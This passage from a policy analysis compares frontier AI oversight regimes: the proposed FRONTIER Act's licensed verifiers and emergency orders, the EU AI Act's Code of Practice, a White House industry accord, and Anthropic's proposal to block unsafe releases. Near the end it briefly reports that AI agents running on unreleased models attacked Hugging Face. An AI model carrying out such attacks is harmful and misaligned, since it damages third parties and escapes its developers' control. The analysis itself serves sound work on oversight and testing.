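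The argument for balancing benefits against risk is that a fixed ceiling on risk could block a model that speeds up vaccine research because it also slightly raises the chance of an attack. The objection is fair, but answering it doesn't require comparing total benefits with total risk. The Under Secretary, who can set minimum requirements for assessments, could make IVOs compare each model with the next best one and check whether the developer has taken every precaution that prevents more harm than it costs. A developer might argue in court that these requirements go beyond the definition, so Congress would do better to write them into the bill.

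### Who decides that the benchmark is met

Congress wrote the benchmark, but no official has to quantify it. Each organization applying for a license submits a plan with its own metrics and methods. The Under Secretary can grant the license only after finding every element of the plan adequate to ensure that the models the organization assesses meet the benchmark. Expert panels can advise on that decision.

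Northgate would decide whether Lark-3 meets the benchmark, using methods that Northgate proposed and an official approved. Pellworth could have an approved plan with stricter tests, and Larkfield would choose between Northgate and Pellworth. The Under Secretary could reduce the difference by requiring every IVO to use certain tests, but the bill leaves that to the Under Secretary's judgment.

The Under Secretary can overrule Northgate indirectly, by revoking its license if the models it verified fail to reach the benchmark. Northgate can keep the license by showing that it reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that Larkfield didn't carry out. Like the vigilant incentives that Bova and colleagues modeled, this gives Northgate a good reason to report what it finds, but only if officials can discover the problems it missed.

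Suppose Northgate finds that Lark-3 fails the benchmark. The bill lists the violations that can lead to a fine, including refusing to hire an IVO, denying it access, missing a deadline and misrepresenting facts in the response. Failing the benchmark is not on the list. Larkfield could answer honestly that it intends to do nothing about Northgate's recommendation, and it is unclear what penalty would follow.

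The bill does require the Under Secretary to make rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and a court could perhaps enforce them through an injunction. But breaking those rules isn't on the list of finable violations either. As drafted, the bill makes it a mandatory minimum duty to hire an IVO and cooperate with it, but perhaps not to meet the benchmark. Adding one line to the penalty clause would fix this.

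### Emergency orders

If Northgate finds that a model misses the benchmark in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's release, its use inside the company, or its further development. The Secretary can also act without a referral and against frontier developers in any tier.

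The process would usually start with a provisional order, which the Secretary can issue before completing a technical assessment. Larkfield normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time. It has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order requires written findings, lasts 90 days and can be renewed only on new findings. Violating an order costs up to $10 million a day, and a person who violates one willfully can go to prison for up to 10 years.

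In June, federal officials made Anthropic withdraw a model while showing almost none of their evidence, as Hadfield complained. Under the bill, the Secretary would have to give Anthropic the information behind such an order at the hearing and bear the burden of justifying the order. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. These limits might not apply to an official who cited another national security ground.

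Developers have reason to worry about how broad the power is. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. A Secretary could argue that a danger that had existed unchanged for a year was "present". Courts could not review a provisional order on ordinary grounds until a final order replaced it, so a mistaken order could keep Lark-3 off the market for more than a month. Risking that delay seems reasonable when the danger is a possible epidemic, especially since the order expires unless the Secretary can justify it.

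### Immunity, state law and the new office

The bill gives IVOs a great deal of protection from lawsuits but gives developers none. If a catastrophic risk occurs, victims can sue the IVO only for death or serious injury, and they must prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Ruth Calder, injured in an attack that hurt nobody else, could probably still sue Northgate for carelessness. If the same attack had injured hundreds of patients, they would have to meet the much harder test.

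Northgate would therefore be more exposed to lawsuits over a small failure than over a large one. Supporters can answer that few certifiers would apply for a license without immunity. Capping Northgate's liability at an amount it could insure would keep some financial pressure on it without threatening to bankrupt it.

States could no longer impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. The sponsors' summary lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. States could still apply general laws, so California's nuisance and unfair competition suit against OpenAI would probably survive. SB 813 might survive too, because it doesn't require developers to hire an IVO.

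Developers would benefit from having one set of rules. In return for the limits on state law, state attorneys general who opt in could receive reports and sue for penalties under the federal law. The bill sets no later start date for those limits, so they would apply from enactment, but the federal framework and audit duties would begin a year later. During that year, there might be nobody who could make Larkfield follow a framework.

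The IVO duty could take much longer. It begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO with room for a client, and the bill sets no deadline for granting that license. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill provides for the office in only a single line of its definitions, although the office would have to write its main rules within 180 days. The bill funds only the registration system, through fees. An office with no money and no staff could delay the adequacy assessment indefinitely without breaking the law. Congress should therefore fund the office in the same bill and delay preemption until the federal duties are in force.

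### The European Union's recognized ways to comply

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a provider can show that it has done so. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting and took comments from companies, researchers and civil society groups. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the Act.

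Under the Code, Larkfield would have to consider four dangers for every covered model: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It would define risk levels, decide which was acceptable and explain why. It would also have to bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model was similar to one already shown to be safe or a proper search found none.

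The experts wrote the method, but Larkfield still proposes what level of safety is enough. In California, that proposal would be nearly final, whereas in Europe the Commission can reject Larkfield's reasoning. A company that doesn't sign the code of practice, such as Meta, must satisfy the Commission in some other way. The main weakness of the European system is that it depends on the Commission having staff who can challenge a developer's evidence.

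A harmonised standard would give providers stronger protection than the Code, because authorities presume that a provider following one meets the duties it covers. For high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, these standards came so late that the EU postponed the duties in 2026.

| EU AI Act duties | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
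| Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring and education | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The postponement shows that when a law relies on private bodies for its details, a slow private body can delay the duty. The argument for postponing is that companies would otherwise have had to comply without knowing what the law required. The EU AI Act allows the Commission to write common specifications itself when suitable standards are missing, a fallback the FRONTIER Act lacks.

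Providers assess most high-risk systems themselves, without a notified body. A company selling a face recognition system needs a notified body if it hasn't fully applied harmonised standards, or if none exist. For AI in a product such as a medical device, the law on that product determines whether an outside check is necessary. The provider normally chooses and pays the notified body. The body's certificate lasts up to four years for biometric systems and up to five for regulated products, which is a long time for software, although a substantial change requires a new assessment.

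No notified body checks general-purpose models, so Lark-3 needs no certificate. But if Tarn's hospital assistant, which runs on Lark-3, counts as a medical device, a notified body may have to examine it before Tarn can sell it. Examining the assistant rather than the model makes sense for the risk of wrong drug doses, which depends on what Tarn built. For the risk of biological weapons, the EU relies on Larkfield's own assessment and on the Commission.

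### The White House Accord

President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The vice president presented it as part of the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

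Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes each company's promise of four layers of control. The company monitors its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and an independent committee of the board receives the reports.

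Larkfield would decide for itself what its controls were intended to do. If it planned to scan one in 1,000 conversations for signs of weapons research and did so, its controls would be operating as intended. Like the Illinois audit, the assessment is a compliance audit against the company's own plans. None of the four layers requires the company to publish the result.

In December the companies agreed to dates, which Stan lists:

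- **By December 31, 2026:** form the internal safety team, hire the outside auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical controls.
- **By January 31, 2027:** put minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

The companies are thus due to hire auditors a month before the deadline for the standards the auditors will check. That could be useful if the auditors help find weaknesses in the draft standards, but an auditor that helps write a standard is less independent when it later checks compliance. The companies set no date for the auditors to finish.

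Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, objects that the Accord doesn't specify who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) warns that two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigor. Schellman sells such assessments and would gain from formal qualifications, but the objection is sound, because nothing in the four layers would stop Larkfield from hiring the consultants who designed its monitoring system to do the assessment.

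Supporters value the Accord for its speed and for getting fierce rivals to accept the same commitments. The signatories disagree about what should follow. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". The Accord's text leaves open whether the commitments could become law.

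The Accord would be much more useful to lawmakers if the companies published who their auditors were and what those auditors examined and found. Otherwise, the public may learn only that six companies signed contracts with auditors. With that information, Congress could see whether enough qualified auditors exist before requiring every large developer to hire one.

### Anthropic's proposal to block unsafe releases

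The FRONTIER Act lets Larkfield release a model unless the Secretary of Commerce finds an imminent catastrophic risk. Amodei's June 2026 essay, which called for regulation like that of the Federal Aviation Administration, goes further on this point. His plan would also let the government block a model that outside tests found unsafe. If the tests were unclear, the Act would favor release, while a system that required approval before release could favor waiting.

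Whether blocking models that fail an outside assessment is worth the delay depends on the accuracy of the tests and the size of the danger. Suppose evaluators test 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous. They block eight of the dangerous models and nine of the 90 safe ones, so more than half of the blocked models are safe. If each wrongly blocked model costs society $200 million in delay, the total is $1.8 billion. If each dangerous model has a 1 percent yearly chance of contributing to a $100 billion attack, blocking eight prevents $8 billion of expected harm a year, and the tests are worthwhile despite their errors. If the chance is 0.1 percent, blocking them prevents only $800 million a year, less than the cost of the delays.

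Companies may also distrust a government that can block a model, particularly after the June order against Anthropic. Published criteria, short deadlines and a right of appeal would reduce the risk of political misuse. A smaller rival might suspect Anthropic of wanting rules that only rich companies can afford. An outside audit costs far less than training a frontier model, so the cost of testing is a weak reason for that suspicion. But a long wait for approval could hurt a company with one product much more than a company with ten.

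A test just before release would also come too late to catch some dangers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, ran on unreleased models. To guard against that kind of failure, the law would have to require testing before a company ran a new model as an agent on its own network, as well as before it sold the model.
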